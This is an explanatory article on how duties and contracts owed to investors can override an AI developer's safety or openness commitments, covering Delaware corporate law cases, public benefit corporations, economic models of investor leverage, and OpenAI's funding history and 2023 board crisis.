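# When obligations to investors override an AI developer's safety or openness choices

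## What do directors owe investors, and when do investors override a developer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies often promise to put safety ahead of profit, or to publish their work for anyone to use. Most also raise money from investors who expect a return. An investor override occurs when a company departs from such a stated preference because of a duty owed to its funders or owners, or because of a contract term or control right they hold. The preference might concern how long to test a model before release, which customers to turn away, or whether to publish a model's trained parameters, known as open weights. Similar conflicts arise over other dual-use technologies, such as encryption and uranium enrichment, which have both ordinary and seriously harmful uses.

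OpenAI, the best-known case, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2017 its co-founder Sam Altman said that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." By October 2025 OpenAI had moved its business into a for-profit corporation in which Microsoft holds about 27%. Latsonas (2026) traces this change in *The Punctilio of Humanity* and asks how profit went from being a threat to the mission to being part of the plan.

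Directors usually have no legal duty to maximize profit, so a developer's promises of restraint don't lapse just because it takes on investors. This is true at least in Delaware, the US state whose corporate law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### Shares, votes and boards

A share of stock carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights give the holder part of the money, through dividends or the proceeds of a sale. Control rights are powers to make decisions, such as voting for directors or vetoing a merger. By default, all shares are common stock with the same rights. A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can separate the two kinds of rights by creating different classes of shares, as Anthropic's does. One person can then hold most of the votes while another has a claim to most of the money.

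The board of directors, not the stockholders, manages the company or supervises the executives who do. Stockholders elect the board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Whoever can choose a majority of the directors can therefore change almost any company policy, including its safety policy, without citing a legal duty.

Young technology companies often raise money from venture capital firms, which buy preferred stock, a class of shares with special rights set out in the company's charter. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the usual deal. The investors get board seats along with their preferred shares, and together they often hold most of the votes. Through the board they can influence budgets, replace senior managers and steer the company toward a sale.

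Vice Chancellor Laster (2013) describes such a bargain in detail in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, a Delaware case over a translation software company. An investment firm later called Wachovia put $5 million into Trados in 2000. Its shares carried a liquidation preference, so if the company was sold, Wachovia would get back its purchase price before common stockholders received anything. Unpaid dividends, at 8% a year, were added to that sum. Wachovia could name a director, and holders of its class of stock could veto changes to the charter, new share issues and any change of control, among other things. None of these rights concerned the product. But a company that spends more than it earns has to keep selling new shares, so a veto over new shares gives investors a say in whether it survives.

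### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders two fiduciary duties, care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves and acting prudently. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation's benefit rather than their own. On Laster's account, the purpose of both duties is to maximize the corporation's long-term value for its residual claimants, who get whatever is left after the company has met its contractual obligations. In a solvent company, these are the stockholders. Directors may also look after employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to that end.

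In practice, this is much looser than the profit mandate it resembles when read alone. The time horizon is long, and directors choose it. Stockholders who want their money sooner cannot tell the board what to do. Laster quotes an earlier ruling that "directors are not thermometers" for registering investors' moods. Courts also enforce the duty leniently.

Delaware judges review directors' decisions under three standards. The default is the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Under this rule, a judge will let a decision stand if any rational business purpose could explain it. When directors adopt defenses against a takeover, judges apply enhanced scrutiny, and the directors must show that they acted reasonably. The strictest standard, entire fairness, applies when most of the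 board has a personal interest in a deal or lacks independence from someone who does.

Suppose an AI company's board holds back a finished model for six months of extra testing, and a stockholder sues over the lost sales. If the directors have no personal stake in the delay, the business judgment rule applies. They can point to the lawsuits, bans or lost customers that a dangerous release might bring. The judge will not ask whether six months was the right length, and the stockholder will almost certainly lose.

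### The craigslist case

The Delaware ruling that comes closest to a profit mandate concerns craigslist, the classified-ads website. Craigslist charged only for job ads in certain cities and apartment listings in New York, and its two controlling owners, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. In 2002 the only other stockholder, Phillip Knowlton, began to demand more revenue. When they resisted, he threatened to sell to a competitor, and in 2004 he sold a 28.4% stake to the auction company eBay. eBay paid $32 million, including $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster.

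The purchase gave eBay a route onto the three-person board. Under cumulative voting, a stockholder can put all its votes behind one candidate, and with three seats open at once a quarter of the shares is enough to fill one of them. Then in 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster answered on January 1, 2008 with three measures:

- They staggered the elections so that only one seat came up each year, which made cumulative voting useless.
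- They offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist first refusal over their stock. The two of them accepted and eBay did not, so its stake fell to 24.9%, just under the quarter it needed.
- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill." If eBay bought even 0.01% more of the company, or an outsider reached 15%, the plan would let holders of the rights buy new shares for a fraction of a cent.

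They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay.

Chancellor Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, struck down the pill and the share offer. He admired the owners' wish to serve communities. But they had chosen the corporate form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, and he held that they could not pursue purely philanthropic ends through a for-profit corporation while another stockholder wanted a return. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He also did not believe that the two had adopted the pill to protect the company's culture, and found that they had done so to punish eBay for competing.

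The conduct that the court allowed craigslist matters just as much for an AI developer. Chandler upheld the staggered board under the business judgment rule, so eBay still lost its guaranteed seat. The court did not order craigslist to charge for more ads. The opinion also includes an argument the owners could have developed further, that free listings attract the people whom employers and landlords' brokers pay to reach. Chandler accepted that the business judgment rule keeps judges from second-guessing rational views about how generous wages or a distinctive culture eventually benefit the business. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they used a takeover defense, which courts examine more closely, and because they made no serious attempt to connect their policy to stockholder value. A board that delays a model for safety reasons can nearly always make that connection.

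### Selling the company

Directors have less freedom once they decide to sell the company. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), a Delaware Supreme Court ruling on the takeover of a cosmetics company, a board that sells control for cash must try to get the best price reasonably available, because its stockholders will have no long-term stake left. Revlon's board had favored its noteholders, whose rights were already fixed by contract, and the court found this inconsistent with loyalty to the stockholders. According to a passage Chandler quotes, a board may consider other groups only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders."

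This makes it risky for the directors of an ordinary corporation that develops AI to accept a lower cash offer because the bidder promises stronger testing. They would have to argue that stockholders gain from the choice, perhaps because the cautious bidder is more likely to complete the purchase. The directors' duty could therefore override a safety preference even without a contract.

It does not force a board to sell. Laster cites two boards that turned bidders away and won in court. Time Inc.'s directors pursued a merger they thought was better over the long run, and the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, kept a poison pill because they valued the company more highly than the bidder did.

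The Trados case raised a different question about sales, namely which stockholders directors serve when stockholders' interests diverge. Trados's revenue grew 25% in 2003, but its venture investors did not expect to make much from the company. Sameer Gandhi, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia and a Trados director, told colleagues that the outlook was "return capital at best." The board replaced the chief executive and adopted a bonus plan that paid managers for achieving a sale even if common stockholders got nothing. In 2005 it sold the company for $60 million.

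Without the bonus plan, the preferred stockholders would have received their full liquidation preference of $57.9 million, and the common stockholders would have received $2.1 million. Instead, the first $7.8 million went to bonuses. The preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million, about a tenth less than their preference, and the common stockholders received nothing. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*, Berger (2013), who had represented the directors, called the facts a common pattern in sales of venture-backed companies.

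Laster held that when directors have a choice, they should generally prefer the interests of the common stockholders. The board must honor the special rights of preferred stock because they are contract rights, but it owes the holders no fiduciary duty to maximize the value of those rights. Trados's directors had not followed a fair process, but they still won because the common stock had no economic value before the sale, so its holders lost nothing.

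A venture fund that wants an AI developer to launch early to attract a buyer can use its vetoes and board seats. But after *Trados*, it cannot credibly tell the other directors that fiduciary duty requires them to follow the fund's timetable.

### When neglect of safety is the breach

Stockholders have also sued boards for giving safety too little attention. These suits are named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision. Under it, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's risks, and must then heed the information it produces.

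In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker that had a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety from management, according to a summary on JD Supra. The directors pointed out that government inspectors visited the plants regularly, but the court answered that complying with regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) nonetheless saw no major change in directors' duty of oversight.

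The second case followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) allowed stockholders to pursue an oversight claim against the directors, though she called the standard for such claims "extremely difficult" to meet. The plaintiffs alleged that none of the board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. They said the audit committee handled risk but never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. They blamed a focus on rapid production and profit. Zurn ruled before any trial, so these remain allegations. JD Supra reported that the directors later agreed to settle for $237.5 million.

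The lead plaintiffs were public pension funds, one for government workers in New York and one for firefighters and police officers in Colorado. So investors do not always press for speed. But the claim protected their money, not the passengers. Zurn acknowledged that the dead and their families were the primary victims, then turned to the losses of the company and its stockholders, which are the losses corporate law covers.

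The duty also requires only that directors monitor dangers and respond to warnings. They can still largely decide how much risk is acceptable. An AI company's board that receives a full report on a model's dangers, discusses it seriously and approves a lawful release has probably done what *Caremark* requires, even if the release turns out badly. A board that never asks for such a report is less likely to have met the duty.

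### Public benefit corporations

Since August 2013, Delaware has also let companies organize as public benefit corporations (PBCs), according to H2O's online casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more benefits to people other than its stockholders. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the named benefits, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The statute does not rank any of these first. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs.

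The form solves the problem Newmark and Buckmaster ran into, because the directors of a PBC can say openly that they will give up some profit for safety, without having to argue that stockholders will gain in the end. The text makes no exception for a sale, so directors could presumably also weigh a bidder's safety record against its price, though courts have yet to test that.

Under Section 365, an informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty to stockholders unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. Without a conflict, a failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets a charter shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

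All of this protects a board that favors investors as much as one that favors the mission. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit, so someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue the developer's directors for balancing badly. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over balancing. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a PBC worth $100 billion, a listing would cut the required holding from about $2 billion to $2 million. Stockholders can use this provision whether they think the board has given up too much profit or neglected safety.

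PBCs must also report to their stockholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted their public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and measures, and it need not publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it.

As of August 2026, when Latsonas wrote, Delaware's courts had not defined what balancing requires in a hard case. Latsonas predicts that, without such rulings, PBCs will benefit from the form's good reputation while continuing to put shareholders first. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns stock in the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can slip into greenwashing because boards have so much leeway. The statute clearly gives boards this leeway, but both views of where it will lead are opinions. A company that wants firmer limits has to write them into its charter, as OpenAI did with its safety clause.

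### How seldom the law decides the matter

None of these rulings required a company to sell a riskier product or drop a safety test. The law comes closest to requiring a board to choose profit when an ordinary corporation is being sold for cash. It also comes fairly close when controlling owners openly reject stockholder value and use defensive measures against a minority investor. Outside those situations, a board can choose to be careful, and a PBC board can state its reasons for doing so.

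Fried and Reiter (2026) start from a more skeptical position in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* but reach a compatible conclusion. They study "mission guardians," people not appointed by investors who can overrule them for the sake of a company's mission. They warn that such guardians can harm both investors and the mission, but find that at OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, any fiduciary duties the guardians owe do not stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit. Ordinary directors have similar legal freedom but different incentives, since investors appoint them and often tie their pay to the share price.

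If duty rarely explains why a developer gave way, the cause may be a contract term or a control right, or it may have nothing to do with investors. To establish an override, the evidence has to show four things:

1. The company stated its preference for safety or openness before the conflict arose.
2. Investors, lenders or an acquirer had an identifiable duty, contract term or control right on their side.
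3. The company changed a decision about what to release, publish, test or refuse.
4. Something connects the right to the change, such as a funding deadline, board minutes, sworn testimony or a threat that came shortly before the reversal.

craigslist meets the first two conditions easily. It fails the third as far as the website is concerned, because neither Knowlton's threats nor eBay's lawsuit made the owners charge for more listings. eBay overrode their plan for protecting the policy, and the policy itself survived. Trados had no safety or openness preference to give up.

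Boeing is harder to classify, because a company can put profit ahead of safety without anyone overriding it. The plaintiffs alleged that Boeing's engineering culture gave way to cost-cutting after it bought another aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. But they attributed the shift to leaders who came from McDonnell Douglas, and they did not allege that an investor had forced it through a veto, contract term or threat.

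Competition is the most serious alternative to investor pressure as an explanation. A developer might shorten its tests because another company is about to release a similar model, even if its own investors are in no hurry. If developers with very different owners moved the same way at the same time, that would suggest competition was the cause. Customers can also apply pressure, since a large buyer may insist on a feature or a date. Some companies are both investors and customers, and in those cases it matters which role they were acting in when they applied the pressure.

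People also change their minds. Latsonas compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everyone about veganism for years and then orders a steak. The friend may have learned something new, or may have been less committed than they sounded. A change of mind is easier to believe when the reasons for it predate the money, or when acting on it requires the company to give something up.

These explanations often apply together. Competition makes it more expensive to stay in the field, so a developer turns to investors, who set terms. It is then useful to ask whether the developer would have made the same decision without those terms. Sometimes no one can tell, because executives who expect investors to object may drop a plan before anyone writes the objection down. A count of proven overrides will miss those cases. It is also possible to see an override where there was none, because an executive may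 cite a duty to investors to excuse a choice that he or she wanted to make anyway. Unless the company was up for sale, Delaware law gives good reason to doubt that excuse.

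## Why does a developer give way when the law leaves it free to refuse?

Directors who are legally free to refuse an investor still need money, computers and skilled staff. Whoever supplies these can press the directors to give way by threatening to stop, without going to court. Shareholders can also sell the company to someone with different plans, even if most of them support its current ones.

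### Selling to a bidder who will drop the policy

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) uses a sale of this kind as its main example of "amoral drift," the tendency of public companies to stop weighing the harm they do to outsiders. In the paper's model, a company chooses between a clean policy and a dirty one that earns more but causes harm. Shareholders care about the harm only when they feel responsible for it. Each then counts a dollar of harm to others as a loss of λ dollars of their own, where λ is between 0 and 1.

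Suppose an AI developer will earn 100 if it tests its next model fully and 110 if it releases the model early, but early release will do 30 of harm to people outside the company. Full testing is better for society, with a net value of 100 rather than 80. If every shareholder gives harm to outsiders a weight, λ, of one half, they value early release at 110 minus half of 30, or 95, and vote for full testing. In general, a shareholder votes for the safe policy when λ is greater than the extra profit divided by the harm, which here is 10/30, or one third.

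Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at 105, and says that if it gets more than half of them, it will force out the remaining holders at 102. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail should sell at 105, because the shares will be worth only 100 under the current policy and can be bought back at that price. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed should also sell, because the remaining holders will get only 102.

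The harm barely affects a shareholder's decision to sell, because a single seller is unlikely to change the outcome. If the chance of changing it is one in 10,000, a shareholder who would subtract 15 for harm in a vote subtracts only 0.0015 when deciding whether to sell. So everyone sells, and the bidder drops the tests. The shareholders and the bidder gain 5 each, and outsiders lose 30.

No one has the same incentive to reverse the change. A buyer who wanted to restore full testing would have to pay 110 for a company that would then be worth 100. Takeovers therefore push companies only toward the unsafe policy.

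This result depends on how people feel about responsibility. Hart and Zingales also consider shareholders who follow Kant's rule of acting only as they would want everyone to act. In the example, these shareholders would weigh a gain of 5 against 15 for the harm and refuse to sell. People who felt guilty about harm they had failed to prevent might buy an unsafe company to reform it, but with these numbers they would need to own more than two thirds of it already.

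The law has also made such bids harder. Delaware rulings make it difficult for a bidder to threaten holdouts with a much lower price, and a board with a poison pill can in effect force the bidder to win a vote first, in which these shareholders would choose safety. Hart and Zingales accept that the drift may be weaker than it once was, but they think it persists, partly because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that they must maximize shareholder value. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, cited Delaware law to defend a fifty-fold increase in the price of Daraprim. Hart and Zingales think he could have left the price alone without fear of a shareholder suit.

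Takeovers explain little about the early years of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies with no public shareholders for a bidder to approach. Investors in a private company usually get influence through their investment contracts.

### Who decides what the contract left open

A funding contract signed today cannot specify how long a developer should test a model it will build in four years, because nobody knows what that model will be able to do. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives the example of IBM and Microsoft, which could not have provided for the rise of the internet in a 1980 contract. The parties can, however, agree in advance on who will decide.

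In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton worked out who should control a project when an entrepreneur with no money needs a wealthy investor to fund it. In their model, the investor cares only about financial returns, but the entrepreneur also values something else about the project, which for an AI developer could be its safety.

The outcome can depend on who controls the release. Using the earlier figures, suppose the investor receives all the profit and would gain 10 from an early release, while the founder would give 15 to avoid the harm it causes. The founder would run the tests, but an investor with control would release the model early, even though the founder loses more than the investor gains. A founder with savings could pay the investor 12 to allow the tests, and both would be better off. But this founder went to the investor for lack of money, and so can't make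 that payment.

Aghion and Bolton found that it can be best for control to depend on how things turn out. Ordinary debt works this way, since the entrepreneur stays in charge until the company defaults. A later comment, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that their result holds only under an additional condition. "Best" here means best for the two people who sign the contract, so harm to the public counts only as far as the entrepreneur minds it.

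*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, an empirical study of venture capital contracts, reports a similar pattern. If the company performs poorly, the investors get full control. As performance improves, the entrepreneurs keep more control. If the company does very well, the investors keep their claims on its cash flow but give up most of their control.

Under terms like these, a safety policy that requires months of extra testing could reduce sales enough to give the investors control, and they could then cut the testing short. A developer whose products already sell well can be careful with less risk of losing control.

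### Money that arrives in stages

Investors can gain power over a company without any contractual right to make its decisions, by funding it in stages. Venture capital firms usually finance a start-up in rounds, and each round reopens the terms. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, explains that their leverage grows as the company's cash runs down. The founders can look for money elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why the ones who know the company best have declined to continue. An investor in that position could refuse to fund the next round unless the company releases an unsafe product early.

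Weiss tests this on the case most favorable to safety, a start-up run by people who want only to do the most good for society. They are considering a safety feature that would add 10 to their product's social value but make it somewhat less profitable. Their investor threatens to withdraw all funding, which would close the company, unless they release the product immediately. The threat's effect depends on how much good the product does without the feature.

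| Social value without the feature | Social value with it | Decision without pressure | Decision under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

When the product is worth 5 without the safety feature, its makers give in to the investor, because a flawed product that does some good is better than none. When it is worth −5 without the feature, they refuse, and society loses a product that could have been made safe. Weiss concludes that yielding to an investor does not prove that managers were corrupt or insincere.

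Weiss argues that only managers who insist on minimizing risk above all else would be immune to this pressure, and that they would also block products that do more good than harm. Fried and Reiter also worry about guardians who do too much. But a reputation for stubbornness may have an advantage that Weiss's example leaves out. An investor who expects the managers to close the company rather than give in gains nothing by threatening them, and loses its own stake if it carries out the threat.

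The threat is most believable when it comes from a venture fund, which expects many of its start-ups to fail and relies on a few large successes. It is much less frightening to a developer with other investors waiting to buy in, so staged financing should put the most pressure on start-ups that are short of cash and have few other sources of funding.

### Investors that supply computing power

Developers of general-purpose AI models need enormous amounts of computing power. Some of the large technology companies that own the data centers are also major investors, so they can withhold computing power as well as money. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital raised by generative AI start-ups in 2023 through mid-October.

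An investor that also supplies a developer's computing power can have great influence without a board seat. Altman once told an interviewer that his company's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of credits for its cloud computing service. A start-up funded this way cannot easily play its investor off against its supplier, because they are the same company.

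These investors also have different goals from venture funds. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to new technology. A technology company might therefore press a developer to move fast even if it expected to earn little from its shares.

Weiss doubts that limiting investors' profits makes them more patient, partly because a cap on the return from shares doesn't limit what an investor earns by selling the developer computing power or by building the developer's models into its own products. OpenAI had a capped-profit structure from 2019 to 2025, which limited investors' returns to a set multiple of what they had put in.

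### Employees paid in shares

Skilled staff are also hard to replace, and at AI start-ups many own part of the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both limited the power of ordinary shareholders, then gave large stakes to employees and technology suppliers, groups the chapter calls "superstakeholders."

Employees who earn only a salary have reason to be cautious, because they may lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails and earn nothing extra if it succeeds. But start-ups rarely have the cash to match the salaries that scarce researchers can command, so they also offer shares, which can make staff rich if a gamble succeeds. Fear of losing a job does little to restrain AI researchers, who can quickly find another. While ordinary shareholders can vote or sell, employees can stop the work by leaving.

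Employees can have large sums at stake. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares to the venture firm Thrive Capital at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A holding worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million. Three months before the sale, employees had threatened to quit en masse after the board fired Altman.

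The chapter presents its account of that episode as speculation, and employees may have had motives other than money, such as trust in Altman or fear that the board would wreck work they believed in. Staff can also use their leverage in favor of caution, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI to start a company with a stated commitment to safety. Employees have power because they are hard to replace, and owning shares is only one influence on how they use it.

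A threat to resign is not a control right, either. If a board gives way to its staff, investors have not overridden it, even if they are pleased with the result. A board may also face pressure from staff and investors at once.

The chapter considers two ways to change these incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. The company could instead borrow at a low interest rate under an agreement that turns the debt into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, including those of the shareholders who pushed for the change. But it would be hard to find enough lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

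### When safety sells

All these accounts assume that safety costs money, but it may also attract customers. If the safe policy were more profitable, every shareholder in Hart and Zingales's model would vote for it, and no bidder could profit by dropping it. For that to happen in the example, customers' trust would have to add more than 10 to the developer's profit under full testing. If it added only 6, the company would be worth 106 with the tests, and a bidder could still buy it at 108, drop the tests and make 2.

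Weiss adds that safety features can raise a company's value by preventing costly accidents. Yet customers can reward only the precautions they know about, and they have less reason to pay for those that protect other people. Weiss suggests that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's may be better understood as public relations, which advertises a commitment to safety rather than enforcing it. If customers can't tell an advertised commitment from an enforced one, they will pay for either.

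A developer may also give way because a reputation for safety can take years to pay off, while a start-up may need its next round of funding in months. Capping profits can make this worse, because owners then have less to gain from the company becoming more valuable later. Weiss therefore expects them to be less willing to give up money now for safety measures that would pay off in the long run.

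Competition doesn't always favor the unsafe policy. Suppose a company can sell 10 units, and each costs 6 to make unsafely or 8 to make safely. At a price of 10, unsafe production earns 40 and safe production earns 20, so caution costs the owners 20. If competition drives the price down to 7, unsafe production earns only 10 and safe production loses money. The owners can then avoid doing harm by closing, which costs them just 10. Hart and Zingales infer that shareholders may be more willing to avoid harm as competition grows.

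Managers and workers, however, may care a great deal about keeping the company in business. And if its only rival has already chosen the unsafe method, withdrawing may give that rival the whole market and prevent no harm. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway. A developer that believes its competitors are less careful has to answer that question whatever its investors want.

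### Shareholders who own a piece of everything

Pension and index funds own shares in many companies, so they bear part of the cost when one company harms others. As Hart and Zingales note, such investors have an interest in the total value of their holdings rather than the value of any one firm. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the AI developer and 1% of every other listed company. Early release brings it 1% of the extra 10 in profit. If more than a third of the 30 in harm falls on the other companies, the fund loses more than it gains, and it should vote for full testing even if its only aim is to make money.

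The same fund might still sell to the bidder at 105. If the bid succeeds, the fund's other holdings will suffer whether or not it sold its shares, so refusing to sell helps only if its stake is large enough to affect the result. Some harms, such as deaths or a loss of privacy, may also have little effect on share prices.

The people with the most influence over a young AI developer are rarely diversified in this way. Founders and employees may have most of their wealth in the company. Venture funds do spread their money, but across start-ups, and they rely on a few big successes, which gives them a reason to favor risk.

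Diversified investors become more important once a company sells shares to the public. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic increase in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value. These shareholders need votes to get their way. If a developer limits outside investors' votes to protect its mission from those who want faster profits, it also weakens the investors who might have defended that mission.

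## How did investors gain leverage over OpenAI's nonprofit board?

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it gave them no vote on who sat on its board. A nonprofit controlled the company, and investors agreed in writing that the nonprofit's mission came before their returns. Even so, the board had to give up its attempt to replace the chief executive in 2023, and by the end of 2025 investors had removed the limit on their profits.

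### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015 and expected donations to pay for its research. A charity has no owners, so nobody could demand a return, but from early on OpenAI needed cloud companies for computing power. The technology news site GeekWire traced OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft through more than 200 documents from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against OpenAI. In 2016, Sam Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft. A year later, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft refused because of the cost. Musk's side selected many of these documents to support his case, so they may leave out evidence that favors OpenAI or Microsoft.

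OpenAI's need for computing power grew beyond what donations could cover. GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, required more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). The company capped returns for both investors and employees, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

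OpenAI repeated the warning in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in its structure. A notice on the cover states that the mission takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit" and that the company might never make one. OpenAI also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation."

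Suppose a single investor puts in $10 million and is first in line for the profits. The investor's share depends on how much the company eventually pays out and on whether returns are capped at 100 times the investment or 10 times.

| Total paid out | Investor, 100× cap | Nonprofit, 100× cap | Investor, 10× cap | Nonprofit, 10× cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
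| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $100 million | $400 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $100 million | $4.9 billion |

The real company had many investors with different caps, but the example shows why a high cap costs investors nothing unless the company does exceptionally well. Venture funds count on such successes, so they might dislike any cap.

In 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's cap on investor returns was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining." She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud services to OpenAI.

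Later investors accepted lower caps on their returns. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post, reports that OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that it was in single digits. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's report of the trial. A footnote to the memo showed an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double that return in four years.

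### Microsoft's money and its veto

Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI in stages: $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In 2019 it also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and got a license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology.

The 2019 agreement gave investors a say in "Major Decisions," which included mergers, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure. These needed approval from limited partners (the outside investors) who had together contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had a veto. Microsoft could not appoint a director or choose the chief executive, and its veto did not matter much until OpenAI wanted to restructure.

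OpenAI's more immediate concern was securing the next payment from Microsoft. During the negotiations in 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can." In 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach that goal to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. OpenAI hired more salespeople and built up its business for corporate customers.

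This is the leverage that Weiss describes in staged financing, and it bypassed the nonprofit's board. Microsoft spoke to Altman, who set targets for the staff. The directors could have objected only if they knew what he had promised.

### November 17 to 22, 2023

On Friday, November 17, four members of OpenAI's board fired Altman: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. He and the head of research quit within hours. Murati, by then chief technology officer, became interim chief executive with less than a day's notice. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman got the news.

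By Saturday evening, Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and anyone who followed him. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. On Sunday morning, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) reported that other investors, including Thrive Capital and Tiger Global, were also working to bring Altman back.

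The board held out on Sunday, replacing Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft.

On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Some venture firms considered suing the directors, according to *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). The firms' contracts gave them a share of the profits but no control. They also had more to fear than Microsoft did, because if the staff moved to Microsoft, the other investors would hold stakes in a company with almost no staff.

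Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was leading a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that the deal had been in its final stages. Mathews expected it to fail without Altman.

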